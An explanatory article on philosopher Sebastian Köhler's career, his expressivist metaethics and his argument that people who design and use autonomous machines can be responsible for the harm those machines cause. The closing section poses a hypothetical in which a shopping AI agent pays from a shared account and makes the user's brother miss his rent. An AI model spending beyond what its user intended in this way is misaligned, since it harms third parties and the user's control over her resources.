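# Sebastian Köhler: his career, his metaethics and his work on responsibility and robots

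## Who is Sebastian Köhler, and how did he come to write about technology?

Sebastian Köhler is Associate Professor of Philosophy at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, a business school. Most of his work is in metaethics, which studies what moral thought and talk are rather than which acts are right or wrong, and he became known in the field for defending expressivism. Expressivists hold that descriptive sentences ("the bridge is closed") express states of mind that represent the world, while normative sentences ("you ought to turn back") express states of mind that direct action. Normative sentences concern what someone ought to do or has reason to do, or what is good. Köhler notes that, on the traditional reading, the states that direct action are plans, intentions, desires or emotions.

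Since 2018 he has also published on artificial intelligence, starting with the responsibility gap. Such a gap arises when a machine causes harm and someone ought to be responsible, but nobody is. For example, an autonomous weapon might do something that would count as a war crime if a soldier did it, or a self-driving car might cause an accident that looks avoidable. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, reconstructs the worry in two steps. First, the machine cannot be responsible, because it lacks some of the capacities that responsibility requires. He assumes this about current systems, as do most philosophers in the debate. Second, the people around the machine seem not to be responsible either, because responsibility requires control over the outcome and the ability to foresee it, and they appear to lack both when a machine acts on its own. Köhler thinks the second step fails, since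 people who design and use such machines answer for them much as they answer for other instruments. He has since written on whether robots matter morally for their own sake, and on conceptual engineering, which evaluates and tries to improve our concepts.

### Training

According to his Frankfurt School staff page, *Sebastian Köhler*, he studied at Bielefeld, the London School of Economics and Cambridge, and took his PhD at Edinburgh. The page gives no dates. His first listed article, a short piece on thought experiments and moral realism, appeared in 2010, and Edinburgh accepted his thesis in 2014.

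In his thesis, *Beyond Frege-Geach*, Köhler (2014) defends expressivism against two problems that he thought the field had neglected while it argued about a more famous one, which the philosopher Peter Geach raised in 1960. He says in the acknowledgements that a friend, Guido Ehrhardt, had suggested "long ago" that he read an introduction to metaethics, and had also convinced him that expressivism was plausible. He may well have already held the view when he arrived in Edinburgh, though he does not say when he adopted it.

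Köhler's supervisor was Michael Ridge, whom he counts in his thesis among the best-known defenders of expressivism. He thanks Ridge for supervisions held in Edinburgh restaurants and for treating him as a colleague from the start. The two wrote together while the thesis was still in progress. Their article "Revolutionary Expressivism" came out in 2013, and an encyclopedia entry on hybrid metaethical theories followed in 2015. Köhler credits Matthew Chrisman with keeping an eye on the bigger picture of the project and introducing him to the work of Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher whose account of meaning the later chapters build on.

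"For me the best way to do philosophy has always been the social way," Köhler writes on the same page, and he went on to work that way in his later career. Of the people he thanks there, Cameron Boult and Ben Ferguson each wrote an article with him in 2020. The acknowledgements of *Instrumental Robots* also name Ferguson, along with Vuko Andrić, who is named in the thesis too.

Köhler drew on his thesis for journal articles for some years. Its second chapter shares a title with "Do Expressivists Have an Attitude Problem?", which he published in *Ethics* in 2013. The titles of the last three chapters all include "Expressivism and All That", and he published two articles with "and All That" in their titles in 2017 and 2018. He was still publishing on the questions of his doctorate when his first work on technology appeared.

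### Posts and teaching

Before Frankfurt, Köhler was a Lecturer at Princeton University and a Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter, roughly a research associate, at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The Frankfurt School does not give the dates or order of these posts, but he presumably held both between his thesis and the end of 2018. The journal received *Instrumental Robots* on 5 December 2018, and Köhler credits the idea to a reading group at the Frankfurt School, so he was taking part in philosophy there by that date and had most likely taken up his post. Duisburg-Essen probably came after Princeton, judging by the people he published with in late 2017 (discussed below).

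He joined as an assistant professor or soon became one. He has that title in an earlier staff biography, which survives as a copy on a course-listing site, Coursalytics' *Sebastian Kohler*. The date of his promotion to associate professor is unclear. He has the new title in the author note under *Responsible AI?* (2020), his December post on the school's blog, but the same note appears word for word on his author page, Frankfurt School's *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Köhler*, so the school may have updated it after publishing the post. He was still an associate professor in June 2026.

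Köhler's department has changed, at least in name. The Humboldt Foundation, which pays for researchers from abroad to work in Germany, places him in "Economics & Law" in its entry for a fellowship that began on 1 October 2022. Köhler gives his address as the Department of Computational Science & Philosophy in "Expressivism, but at a Whole Other Level", first published in 2023.

His teaching has also moved toward technology. The school's earlier biography mentioned only its degree programme in Management, Philosophy & Economics. The current list adds the bachelor's degree in Computational Business Analytics and the Master of Applied Data Science. Many of his students will therefore build or use the kind of system he writes about.

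He also runs the FS Philosophy Forum, a Frankfurt School series of talks open to anyone interested in philosophy. Speakers talk for 30 to 40 minutes and then take questions. They often circulate the paper beforehand, but reading it is optional. The list of past talks goes back to 2019. Little of the 2026 programme is specifically about technology. In February Rainer Hegselmann spoke on computer models of public discourse, polarisation and disinformation. Daniel Wodak of the University of Pennsylvania followed in March with "Condorcet and Converge", and the school announced Ben Ferguson, now at Warwick, for April and Singa Behrens of Goethe University for May.

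In 2022, Köhler hosted a younger researcher who came to Frankfurt on a fellowship to work with him on metaethics. The Humboldt Foundation lists the fellow's topics as well-being, normativity, expressivism, metaethics and prudential discourse (talk about what is good for a person), but not AI. This suggests that other philosophers still saw Köhler as a metaethicist even as he was publishing on AI. "Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering", which he wrote with Johannes Himmelreich, came out that same year.

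### The route to technology

Köhler's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes a 2021 article from a bioethics journal on reducing the risk of dementia in mid-life. The article is missing from his staff page and has no connection with anything else he has written. Coursalytics also attaches a video of a plenary talk at an Alzheimer Europe conference to his biography. Both almost certainly belong to someone else with the same name, so they are not good evidence of his interests. PhilPeople also lists two 2025 papers in the journal *Synthese* on conceptual ethics, which asks which concepts we ought to use. These are missing from the staff page too, but they fit his other work and there is no reason to doubt that they are his. As of June 2026, neither list had anything dated 2026.

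Without the dementia paper, Köhler's early journal articles are all in metaethics. The staff page lists eight from before 2018. The first sign of a new subject is a 2018 book chapter, "Technologically Blurred Accountability?", which he wrote with Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer.

Several facts link the chapter to Duisburg. In *Neil Roughley PhEEL*, Roughley gives September 2009 as the start of his professorship at Duisburg-Essen and lists metaethics first among his fields, so he and Köhler shared an interest before they wrote the chapter. It appeared in *Moral Agency and the Politics of Responsibility*, whose four editors all worked at the same university's Institute for Development and Peace. Ulbert, Finkenbusch and colleagues conceived the volume as a book about global governance rather than AI, covering who is responsible for what when states no longer hold most of the power, and how to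 assign blame among many actors. Autonomous machines are also only one of the chapter's cases, alongside harms to which many people contribute and "nudging", the steering of people's choices by the way options are presented. The three authors asked whether technology unsettles our everyday idea of responsibility, and they thought that idea more robust than its critics did. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show whose idea the chapter was.

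The date on the title page is slightly misleading. The record for the volume's *Introduction* (2017) gives 13 November 2017 as the publication date, so the authors must have finished the chapter before then. The circumstances suggest that Köhler was still in Duisburg when he worked on it. If so, he was interested in technology before a business school hired him, and did not take up the topic because its students cared about it.

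The early Frankfurt biography fits this. The school wrote that he was "currently" interested in responsibility and in surrounding concepts such as personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time, and did not mention technology. The text is undated, but around 2018 is a fair guess. It lists *The Journal of Philosophy*, where he first published in 2017, but not *Erkenntnis*, *Philosophical Studies* or *The Philosophical Quarterly*, where he published between 2018 and 2020 and which appear in the current biography. Such lists are always selective, however. "Moral Responsibility Without Personal Identity?", also from 2018, defends the view that being responsible for an act presupposes being the person who did it, and the argument does not involve robots. Most likely, responsibility was his subject and he came to machines as a hard case of it.

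The Frankfurt School added technology to its description of his research only later. Its current English biography lists "research interests in the ethics of emerging information technologies". In the German version of *Sebastian Köhler*, the school says a little more strongly that he is currently working on ethical questions about new information technologies.

*Instrumental Robots* was his first journal article on the subject and the first work on it that he wrote alone. In the acknowledgements, Köhler credits the idea to the Philosophy Reading Group at the Frankfurt School, which is the closest he comes to explaining its origins. He also thanks Roughley and Sauer, his co-authors on the chapter, and Himmelreich, his co-author two years later. The paper replies to a 2018 article by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who had proposed treating people and their machines as collaborators. The group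 may have been reading Nyholm, but Köhler does not say so. The journal published the paper on 19 August 2020, twenty months after receiving it.

Four months later he wrote about the matter for a general audience in *Responsible AI?*, a post dated 18 December 2020 on the school's blog, under the heading of the bachelor's programme in Management, Philosophy & Economics. Köhler asks who bears moral responsibility when an autonomous machine causes harm, and introduces this as the kind of question that concerns "us" in that degree. His answer depends on two senses of "autonomy". A strongly autonomous agent chooses its own objectives and the means to them, while a weakly autonomous one chooses only the means to an objective somebody else has set.

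Strong autonomy can shift responsibility from one agent to another. If Smith hires Jones to do a car's yearly maintenance and Jones fails to do it, Jones is to blame for the fault that goes unnoticed. Weak autonomy cannot shift responsibility. Köhler imagines a man, Jackson, who orders a dog to destroy a neighbour's expensive furniture and then just watches. The dog decides how best to tear into the sofa, but Jackson is responsible for the damage because he gave it the task. Köhler argues that machines are in the dog's position. Their users, designers and manufacturers can therefore be responsible for what the machines do, even if they don't control exactly how the machines carry out their tasks.

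This works well as popular philosophy, but the example is easier than the cases that worry people. Jackson wants the furniture destroyed, whereas nobody wants the accidents that open the post. Extending the point from a man who orders damage to an engineer who tried to prevent it takes a further argument about risk and care, which Köhler had made in *Instrumental Robots* but leaves out here. The distinction between strong and weak autonomy is also rougher than anything in the article. A dog that chases a cat unprompted has arguably set its own objective, but we still don't hold it morally responsible. In the article, Köhler avoids this problem by declining to say which capacities responsibility requires.

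Köhler has published very little about his own motives. He says where the idea for one paper came from, presents the question as one for his students, and says in both the article and the post that recent advances in machine learning make it pressing. He does not explain in these texts why a metaethicist in particular should take it up. It is an inference from dates and names that responsibility came first and that Duisburg colleagues drew him towards technology. His data science teaching may have influenced later work such as "Good Classification Matters" (2025), on conceptual engineering in data science. But it is very unlikely to have prompted his first work on technology, because the early biography, written when the chapter with Roughley and Sauer was probably already in print, does not mention the teaching.

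## What does he defend in metaethics?

Köhler has defended expressivism since his doctorate. Expressivists think that "lying is wrong" expresses a different kind of state of mind from "the door is shut", even though the sentences look alike and people assert, deny and argue about both. He has changed his mind about how to describe the state of mind that moral sentences express.

In his thesis Köhler splits expressivism into two claims. The first is that any declarative sentence gets its meaning from the judgement that people conventionally express when they assert it. To explain what "the door is shut" means, we describe what it is to judge that the door is shut. The second claim is about the judgements themselves. The judgement that the door is shut is true if and only if it represents the world correctly, while the judgement that lying is wrong consists at least partly in a conative attitude,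 which is a state that can move someone to act, such as disapproval. A speaker who calls lying wrong expresses this attitude without describing it, so she isn't talking about herself.

### Why the view attracts naturalists

Naturalists want an account of moral thought that fits the world as the sciences describe it. The rival view, which Köhler calls representationalism, makes this difficult because it explains moral judgements by the facts they represent, so its defenders have to say what kind of facts these are.

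If moral facts are of their own kind, over and above all others, it is unclear how anyone could know about them, or why two acts that are alike in every other respect can't differ in whether they are wrong. If they are ordinary facts under another name, representationalists have trouble explaining moral disagreement. Köhler takes an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary calls meek and gentle people good, while the cannibals use the word for people who are bold and collect many scalps. If "good" stood for whatever quality each side applies it to, the two sides would mean different things and so would not disagree, but we think they do. Expressivists can explain this as a clash of attitudes, like that of a couple who agree on all the facts but want to spend the evening differently.

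Expressivists can also easily explain why moral judgements move people. If someone says she has most reason to give thirty percent of her income to charity but feels no motivation to do it, we think she is irrational or insincere. Köhler accepts a broadly Humean theory of motivation, on which representing the world never moves anyone without a conative attitude, such as a desire. The simplest explanation of why moral judgements motivate is then that they already contain such an attitude.

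Köhler doesn't treat any of this as proof. He thinks philosophers should compare theories by their overall balance of "plausibility points", a phrase he borrows from David Enoch. He also assumes for the sake of argument that representationalists can't meet the challenges, though many of them think they can.

Representationalists who believe in special moral facts also risk ending up with an error theory, on which moral judgements are never true because the facts they are meant to describe don't exist. In "Revolutionary Expressivism" (2013), Köhler and Michael Ridge argue that if the error theory is correct, we should become expressivists. This is a proposal for changing our moral thinking, so it could be right even if expressivism doesn't describe what people mean by "wrong" today.

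### The Frege-Geach problem

Someone can accept the conditional "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" and have nothing against lying, so "lying is wrong" doesn't express disapproval of lying when it follows "if". Yet the conditional and "lying is wrong" together entail that getting your brother to lie is wrong, and this inference is valid only if "lying is wrong" means the same in both premises. An expressivist therefore has to explain what state of mind the whole conditional expresses, and why it would be inconsistent to accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

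The problem already arises with the word "not". If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, then "not lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of not lying. That leaves no attitude for the much weaker sentence "lying is not wrong" to express.

In *The Frege-Geach Objection to Expressivism*, Köhler (2012) defends a solution by the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who had worked it out in detail without accepting expressivism himself. Schroeder introduces a general attitude called "being for" and gives its objects more structure. To think lying wrong is to be for blaming people for lying, and the word "blaming" adds another place where "not" can go.

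| Sentence | Simple expressivism | Schroeder's version |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is wrong | Disapproval of lying | Being for blaming for lying |
| Not lying is wrong | Disapproval of not lying | Being for blaming for not lying |
| Lying is not wrong | No attitude left | Being for not blaming for lying |

Two states of being for are inconsistent if and only if their objects are, so the first and third sentences conflict, as they should. John Skorupski objected that the problem returns for any sentence that expresses being for an action directly. If "one ought to give to charity" expresses being for giving to charity, there is again no room for the "not". Köhler replies that Schroeder can deny that natural languages contain such declarative sentences. If any sentences express bare being for, they may be imperatives or interjections. This reply saves Schroeder's proposal from contradiction. But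 Köhler expects no such declaratives mainly because they would raise the Frege-Geach problem, and a critic could fairly find that reason too convenient.

Two years later, in the thesis, he set the problem aside. He thought that philosophers had made enough progress on it for cautious optimism, and that even an imperfect solution might be acceptable if expressivism did well elsewhere. Nobody could tell how well it did elsewhere while the debate stayed on one objection. He also thought that work on other problems would show how much depended on this one, and it turned out that a good deal did.

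### What kind of attitude is it?

The first neglected problem is to say which attitude moral judgement consists in. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that approving of what Alice does can't be the same as approving of the sound of her new violin. It has to be moral approval, and an expressivist's account is circular if it can explain moral approval only as the state of thinking something morally good.

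This puts expressivists in a dilemma. They might introduce an attitude found only in moral or other normative thinking, but that is uninformative, and naturalists will want to know where the attitude comes from. Or they might reduce the attitude to ordinary ones, such as a desire with some special feature. But for any such desire, it seems to be an open question to a competent speaker whether someone who has it is thereby making a moral judgement. The reduction therefore appears to miss what is moral about the judgement.

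Köhler replied in *Ethics* in 2013, and again in his thesis, that representationalists face the same dilemma about moral facts. Either these facts are of their own kind, which makes them mysterious, or they are ordinary facts, which don't seem to be moral. Representationalists have already found ways to answer the second problem, and he argues that expressivists can borrow them. For example, "Is water H₂O?" was an open question for competent speakers until chemists settled it, and psychologists might likewise discover that moral judgements are a certain kind of conative attitude.

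The other way is to collect the truisms about moral judgement and turn them into a description. For example, someone who judges an act wrong will normally tend to avoid it, be angry with people who do it and feel guilty about doing it herself. Let T stand for everything in the cleaned-up list. Then the theory is that exactly one kind of state fits it:

∃x (T(x) ∧ ∀y (T(y) ↔ y = x))

The description doesn't mention moral judgement, so it isn't circular. A reduction succeeds if some familiar attitude fits the description. The result may not be obvious to speakers, just as they can follow rules of grammar without being able to state them.

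Köhler notes that the same method also makes the first half of the dilemma defensible, and he says he finds this option attractive. If no familiar attitude fits the description, moral judgement can be its own kind of attitude, and we can still say a lot about it. Naturalists only need our best psychology to have room for a state with that role.

This option also helps with an objection by David Merli. He imagines a distant planet where people talk about morality just as we do, but their moral talk expresses a different attitude. If we could still disagree with them about what is wrong, then the expressivist has identified moral judgement with the wrong thing. Köhler also offers reductionists a reply, which is that moral judgement may be one attitude in us and another in them, much as some philosophers think that the same mental state could be a different physical state in another creature.

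The argument from parity shows that the dilemma is no special reason to reject expressivism, but not that either side has escaped it. The argument also depends on expressivists being able to solve the Frege-Geach problem, which Köhler had set aside. One of his truisms is that judging something wrong can stand in all the logical relations that words like "not" and "if" express, and no conative attitude can do so without a solution to that problem.

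### Believing that lying is wrong

People say "she believes that lying is wrong" as readily as "she believes that the door is shut". Expressivists once replied that moral judgements aren't really beliefs, but the expressivists called quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, want to keep the ordinary way of talking. A common suggestion on their behalf is that a belief is any state that people conventionally express by asserting a sentence that can be true or false. On this view, such a sentence only needs declarative form and norms for its proper use, and "lying is wrong" has both.

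In *Expressivism, Belief, and All That*, Köhler (2017) objects that this account is incomplete because it doesn't explain the contents of beliefs. The content of her belief is *that lying is wrong*, and someone else might hope or fear the same thing. If we explain this content as a moral fact that her belief represents, we have given up expressivism.

In his thesis, Köhler distinguishes semantic theories from metasemantic ones. A semantic theory assigns meanings to sentences, and might include the statement that "lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong. A metasemantic theory explains why sentences have the meanings they have. Köhler treats expressivism as a metasemantic theory. An expressivist can then use the same semantics for "lying is wrong" as for "the door is shut", and disagree with representationalists only about why sentences have their meanings. According to its abstract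 on PhilPeople, his 2018 article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, "Expressivism, Meaning, and All That", examines which accounts of content are open to someone who understands expressivism in this way.

Köhler's own account is deflationary, meaning that he explains what "that"-clauses do for us without bringing in anything they stand for. He takes the idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who applied it to statements about meaning. Consider:

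"Heinrich ist ein Imker" means that Heinrich is a beekeeper.

On Sellars's reading, the speaker uses the English sentence as a sample. She tells us that the German sentence has the relevant properties, and shows us which ones they are by producing an English sentence that shares them. Köhler compares this to telling someone what a stranger looks like by pointing at a person who looks similar. The listener learns what she needs to know even if nobody could describe the resemblance.

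To extend this to beliefs, he takes the sample to illustrate a conceptual role. A state's conceptual role is the part it plays in thinking: what leads to it, how it figures in reasoning and what it leads us to do. When we say "she believes that lying is wrong", we are saying that she has a belief with the same role as the state we would express by saying "lying is wrong". We don't need a moral fact to make sense of this, or even a proposition for her to be related to.

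Beliefs can then come in two kinds. Seeing the door leads me to believe that it is shut, and that belief affects what I do only if I already want to go out. A belief that lying is wrong has few if any links to the senses, but it has a direct link to motivation. Both count as beliefs because both play the right role in reasoning.

Köhler leaves some of this as a sketch. He suggests that when people desire or hope that something is so, the "that"-clause picks out a role related to that of the matching belief, but he claims only to give grounds for optimism about this. He doesn't spell out the role of any particular moral concept either. And he says that, to take part in reasoning in the right way, states need whatever inferential relations would solve the Frege-Geach problem.

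### Dropping desires and plans

The 2017 article still treated normative beliefs as having the causal profile of conative attitudes. In *Expressivism, but at a Whole Other Level*, Köhler (2023) argues that expressivists needn't identify moral judgements with desires or plans, or model them on such states. On his view, a moral judgement can be purely a belief in everyday psychological terms.

Expressivism remains as a claim at a deeper level, about what makes any mental state the state it is. Köhler's "conceptual role expressivism" is one way to develop this claim. On this view, a state is a belief because of how it figures in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. It is representational in the sense that matters only if we have to mention that it tracks some property in order to explain its content. We have to do this for the belief about the door, but expressivists deny that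 we have to for the belief about lying. They can even agree that people with good judgement reliably notice which acts are wrong, as long as this plays no part in explaining what "wrong" means.

This view develops naturally from an option he liked in 2014, that moral judgement might be an attitude of its own kind. It means he doesn't have to say which desire or plan a moral judgement is. But it relies heavily on the notion of tracking, which is hard to define. Numbers don't cause anything, so if tracking has to be causal, beliefs about numbers aren't representational either. That would group them with moral beliefs, which most expressivists don't want. Köhler says that nobody has yet worked out a non-causal notion of tracking in detail.

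### The "hiyo" objection

James Brown, who had himself recommended combining expressivism with conceptual roles, makes the most direct criticism in *Conceptual Role Expressivism and Defective Concepts*. Adapting an example from James Dreier, he imagines a concept, *hiyo*, whose rule is that you accept that someone is hiyo if you want to accost him and reject it if you don't. The rule is clear, but nobody understands the thought "if Bob is hiyo, then a dingo is near", and nobody could infer from Bob's being hiyo that a dingo is near. Brown calls such concepts defective.

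*Hiyo* resembles *wrong* as expressivists describe it. Both have an essential link to what people want or do, and neither requires a special property for us to detect. Expressivists therefore have to explain why we can reason with *wrong* but not with *hiyo*. Some representationalists can say that a concept is in order only if it refers to something that makes its rules correct, but expressivists can't say this about moral concepts.

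Brown argues that Köhler's 2017 account doesn't help, because a state could arise from the wish to accost Bob and still interact with a person's other states in just the pattern that logic requires. By Köhler's standard, *hiyo* would then be as good a concept as *wrong*. Brown offers expressivists his own solution, but thinks it makes expressivism much less distinctive than its supporters claim.

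Köhler could accept the conclusion. If people reasoned with *hiyo* in all the usual ways, it would be odd to insist that they didn't understand it, and the original example seems meaningless because its rule includes no such reasoning. It wouldn't be enough to point out that *hiyo* starts from a desire while *wrong* leads to motivation, since we could easily reverse the rule. But accepting the conclusion wouldn't answer the harder half of the objection, because expressivists would still have to explain what about the role of *wrong* makes it fit for reasoning, instead of just adding that fitness to the description.

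Köhler has since taken up this half. In "Saving Conceptual Role Expressivism from Defect", published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2025 and listed by PhilPeople, he grants that the theory has a "central gap" because it doesn't explain what gives normative concepts the kind of content that lets them figure in complex thoughts and genuine inferences. He then proposes an explanation. The title almost certainly alludes to Brown's. The gap is a version of the Frege-Geach problem about concepts instead of sentences, so the question he moved beyond in 2014 is now the main one for his own theory.

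### Personal identity

In "Moral Responsibility Without Personal Identity?" (2018), Köhler defends the link between responsibility and identity against a line of argument that began with Derek Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters for our practical concerns. David Shoemaker developed that claim into a sharper challenge about responsibility.

Two later papers, whose abstracts are also on PhilPeople, are closer to his metaethics. "Disagreeing About Who We Are" (2020) starts from disputes about identity that seem impossible to resolve but aren't just about words. Some philosophers conclude from these disputes that identity is a matter of convention, but Köhler uses them to motivate a different view. In "The Responses That Matter" (2024), he criticises the idea that a person's identity over time depends on attitudes and practices, such as holding people to account.

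## What does he say about robots, as causes of harm and as objects of moral concern?

Köhler argues that the people who build and use robots can be responsible for the harm that robots cause. He also thinks we can't settle whether robots matter morally for their own sake without asking whether they have minds.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote his original claim that nobody has enough control over what certain machines do to take responsibility for it. Robert Sparrow applied the worry to autonomous weapons three years later. According to Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Sparrow argued that the programmers can't fully predict or control such a weapon and that the commanders' orders don't fully determine what it does. He added that holding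 the weapon itself responsible makes no sense either, because it can't suffer punishment.

When a machine causes harm for which someone ought to be responsible, the argument that Köhler reconstructs runs as follows:

1. Only a moral agent, meaning an agent with the capacities that moral responsibility requires, can be responsible, and the machine isn't one.
2. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
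3. Nobody could control or foresee what the machine did, because it acted on its own.
4. So nobody is responsible.

In 2016, John Danaher raised a related worry about what he called a "retribution gap". People who suffer harm want to see someone punished, but if no human deserves blame and punishing a machine is pointless, this wish has no proper target.

In their 2018 chapter, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer sort the arguments for a gap into two kinds. The causal arguments are that technology involves people in bringing about harm in ways our everyday idea of responsibility doesn't cover. The epistemic arguments are that people can't know enough about what the technology will do. They conclude that the causal arguments don't establish a genuine gap in any of their cases, including autonomous machines. They also point out that anyone who speaks of a gap already assumes there are facts about who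 is accountable, which is part of the everyday idea. The chapter only sketches the reply about foresight that Köhler worked out in *Instrumental Robots*.

### Do a car and its passenger act together?

Köhler grants that current AI systems are agents. He follows Christian List and Philip Pettit, who require three things of an agent: states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to intervene when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, plausibly has all three, since it represents the board position, aims to win and chooses moves accordingly. Köhler uses "minimal agent" for an agent that, like a dog, lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility.

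He also grants Nyholm's claim that these systems exercise supervised agency, meaning that they pursue a goal under rules while an authority watches and can stop them or take over.

Nyholm infers that these robots act together with their supervisors. He says that a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to is collaborating with the parent. A self-driving car resembles the second child because someone else chooses where it goes. Nyholm therefore draws on theories of responsibility for joint action. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Likewise, a driver who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for what it does. If the manufacturer monitors and updates the car, responsibility lies mainly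 with the manufacturer. Nyholm based these two cases on crashes in 2016. After a fatal crash, Tesla insisted that the customer is always in control, while Google accepted some responsibility when its car hit a bus.

Köhler accepts these verdicts but not the explanation. People who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike strangers who happen to walk side by side. On some theories a machine couldn't share one at all. Margaret Gilbert thinks that sharing an intention creates obligations, which only moral agents can have, and John Searle thinks that such intentions are a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler therefore uses the theory that he considers most favourable to Nyholm, Michael Bratman's. On this theory, two agents share an intention to do something if and only if:

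1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. Both of these facts are common knowledge between them.

Suppose a passenger tells her car to drive to her house. She intends to use the car to get home, and the car intends to reach the address. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home. The first condition can therefore fail even though the car does its job and she supervises it properly, so supervised agency isn't enough for acting together. Nyholm has said elsewhere that he means collaboration within a hierarchy, but this doesn't help, because even in Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to groups in which one member gives orders, the members still need a shared intention.

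This is a good argument, though it doesn't rule out that some machine could share an intention, and Köhler leaves that open. Nyholm might answer that by "collaboration" he meant only pursuing someone else's goal under that person's supervision. But a police dog does that too, and we can explain its handler's responsibility without calling the two partners. Köhler also points out that Nyholm's own questions for finding the responsible person, such as who can stop the car and who understands how it works, are the ones we would ask about an instrument.

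### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler proposes extending our norms about the use of animals to AI. When people ride horses, train dogs to find drugs or keep cats to control pests, these norms already determine who is responsible if something goes wrong. He gives examples of the duties involved but doesn't claim to list them all.

| Who | Duties with a dog | Duties with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
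| Trainer or designer | Train it well enough for the job, give the user reasonable control, explain the risks and make sure that users are trained | Train it well enough for the job, ensure reasonable control, build in safety measures and check that all this works |
| User | Know the risks, check that it is trained for the purpose and protect bystanders | Protect bystanders, never use it to cause unnecessary harm and avoid changes that make it more dangerous |

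Köhler thinks the duties are stricter for AI because designers and users have more control over it than over an animal. This is doubtful for some systems that learn, since a handler may well predict her dog better than an engineer can predict a large neural network. But his approach doesn't depend on the comparison, because poor control raises the risk, and people who take greater risks owe more care or shouldn't use the instrument at all.

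He also thinks the user's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the instrument is an agent. If a dog and a simple machine that works partly by chance each have a five percent chance of harming a bystander, the people who use them are equally responsible. He says he lacks the space to argue for this and relies on the example.

This lets him answer the claim that nobody could foresee what the machine would do. The claim can mean two things, and the first is that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour at all. Such unpredictability is harmless in a chess engine, but anyone who sends an armed robot into battle without being able to predict what it will do is reckless, and so responsible for the results.

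The second is that the machine is reliable but nobody can completely rule out harm, as with a well-trained attack dog. Whether the dog's user is responsible for an injury depends on how likely and serious the harm was, and on whether she and the trainer took due care. Johannes Himmelreich had given a similar reply about weapons. As Oimann and Tollon explain it, a commander who can't control the harm can still control the risk of it. Köhler can therefore accept that responsibility requires control (step 2) and deny that the machine's independence removes it (step 3).

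Sometimes someone gets hurt even though the risk was low and everyone took due care. Köhler agrees that nobody is responsible in such a case, but he calls it an accident rather than a responsibility gap. A gap exists only if someone ought to be responsible, and he thinks nobody ought to be after a true accident.

### Accidents, gaps and answers

Danaher could reply that people will still want someone to punish. They probably will, but wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it. Oimann and Tollon report that Steven Kraaijeveld has made much the same objection to Danaher.

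A more serious worry is about harm to which many people contribute. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects to Nyholm that fears of a gap are still justified when several people are involved without obviously collaborating. Köhler doesn't say how to divide responsibility between designers and users. But not knowing how to divide it is different from a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

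A case would be harder for Köhler if many people each took a small, acceptable risk and the total risk were unacceptable. Nobody would have broken a duty, yet it seems wrong to call the resulting harm a mere accident. Köhler could say that someone had a duty to check the whole system. This is plausible for a car made by one manufacturer, but less so for software that many companies build out of one another's parts.

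Nyholm doesn't seem to have published a reply to Köhler. In his original article, Nyholm accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could arise if people completely lost control of advanced robots. Köhler's approach suggests that even then we should ask who took the risk of releasing them.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the gap for the opposite reason, because he thinks too many people are responsible. He understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can properly ask you to explain and justify what you did. In his view, you are answerable for harm if you caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if you did everything the duty required. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite having taken every care. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the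 parents that it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. If both people took due care, Köhler would call this an accident for which nobody is responsible, while Kiener would say both must answer for it. With a real car, engineers, testers, regulators and others would have to answer too. Kiener admits this creates a problem, because we can't hold everyone answerable in practice and it would be unfair to pick out a few.

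The two views are close, since neither blames Carol or Dan. They differ over whether owing an answer is a kind of responsibility, which is partly a question about the concept of responsibility. Kiener is right that "it was an accident" shouldn't end the conversation with the victims. But he also argues that once people answer to one another in this way, we no longer need to find someone to blame unless their answers reveal a fault. That is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks that a killing by a machine calls for blame.

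### A personal agent that goes shopping

The following example applies Köhler's view to something he doesn't discuss, AI agents that buy things through their users' accounts. Suppose a woman asks such an agent to replace her broken washing machine. It finds a good one at night and pays from an account she shares with her brother, whose rent payment then fails.

The developer should have trained the agent for this kind of purchase and tested it with shared accounts. It should also have built in spending limits, made the agent ask before large payments and warned users about the risks. The woman should have thought about which accounts she was connecting and who else depended on them, and she shouldn't have switched off the safeguards. If either of them failed to do these things, we can trace responsibility to that failure. If neither did, Köhler would call the missed rent an accident. Kiener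 would add that she and the developer still owe her brother an explanation, and she should probably also pay his rent.

It is less clear that the agent is supervised. The woman can disconnect it and the developer can update it, but nobody was watching when it paid. An article on AIhub lists speed among the causes of an "accountability vacuum", because autonomous systems can act before people can step in. Supervision matters here because Köhler makes his argument only for systems that exercise supervised agency.

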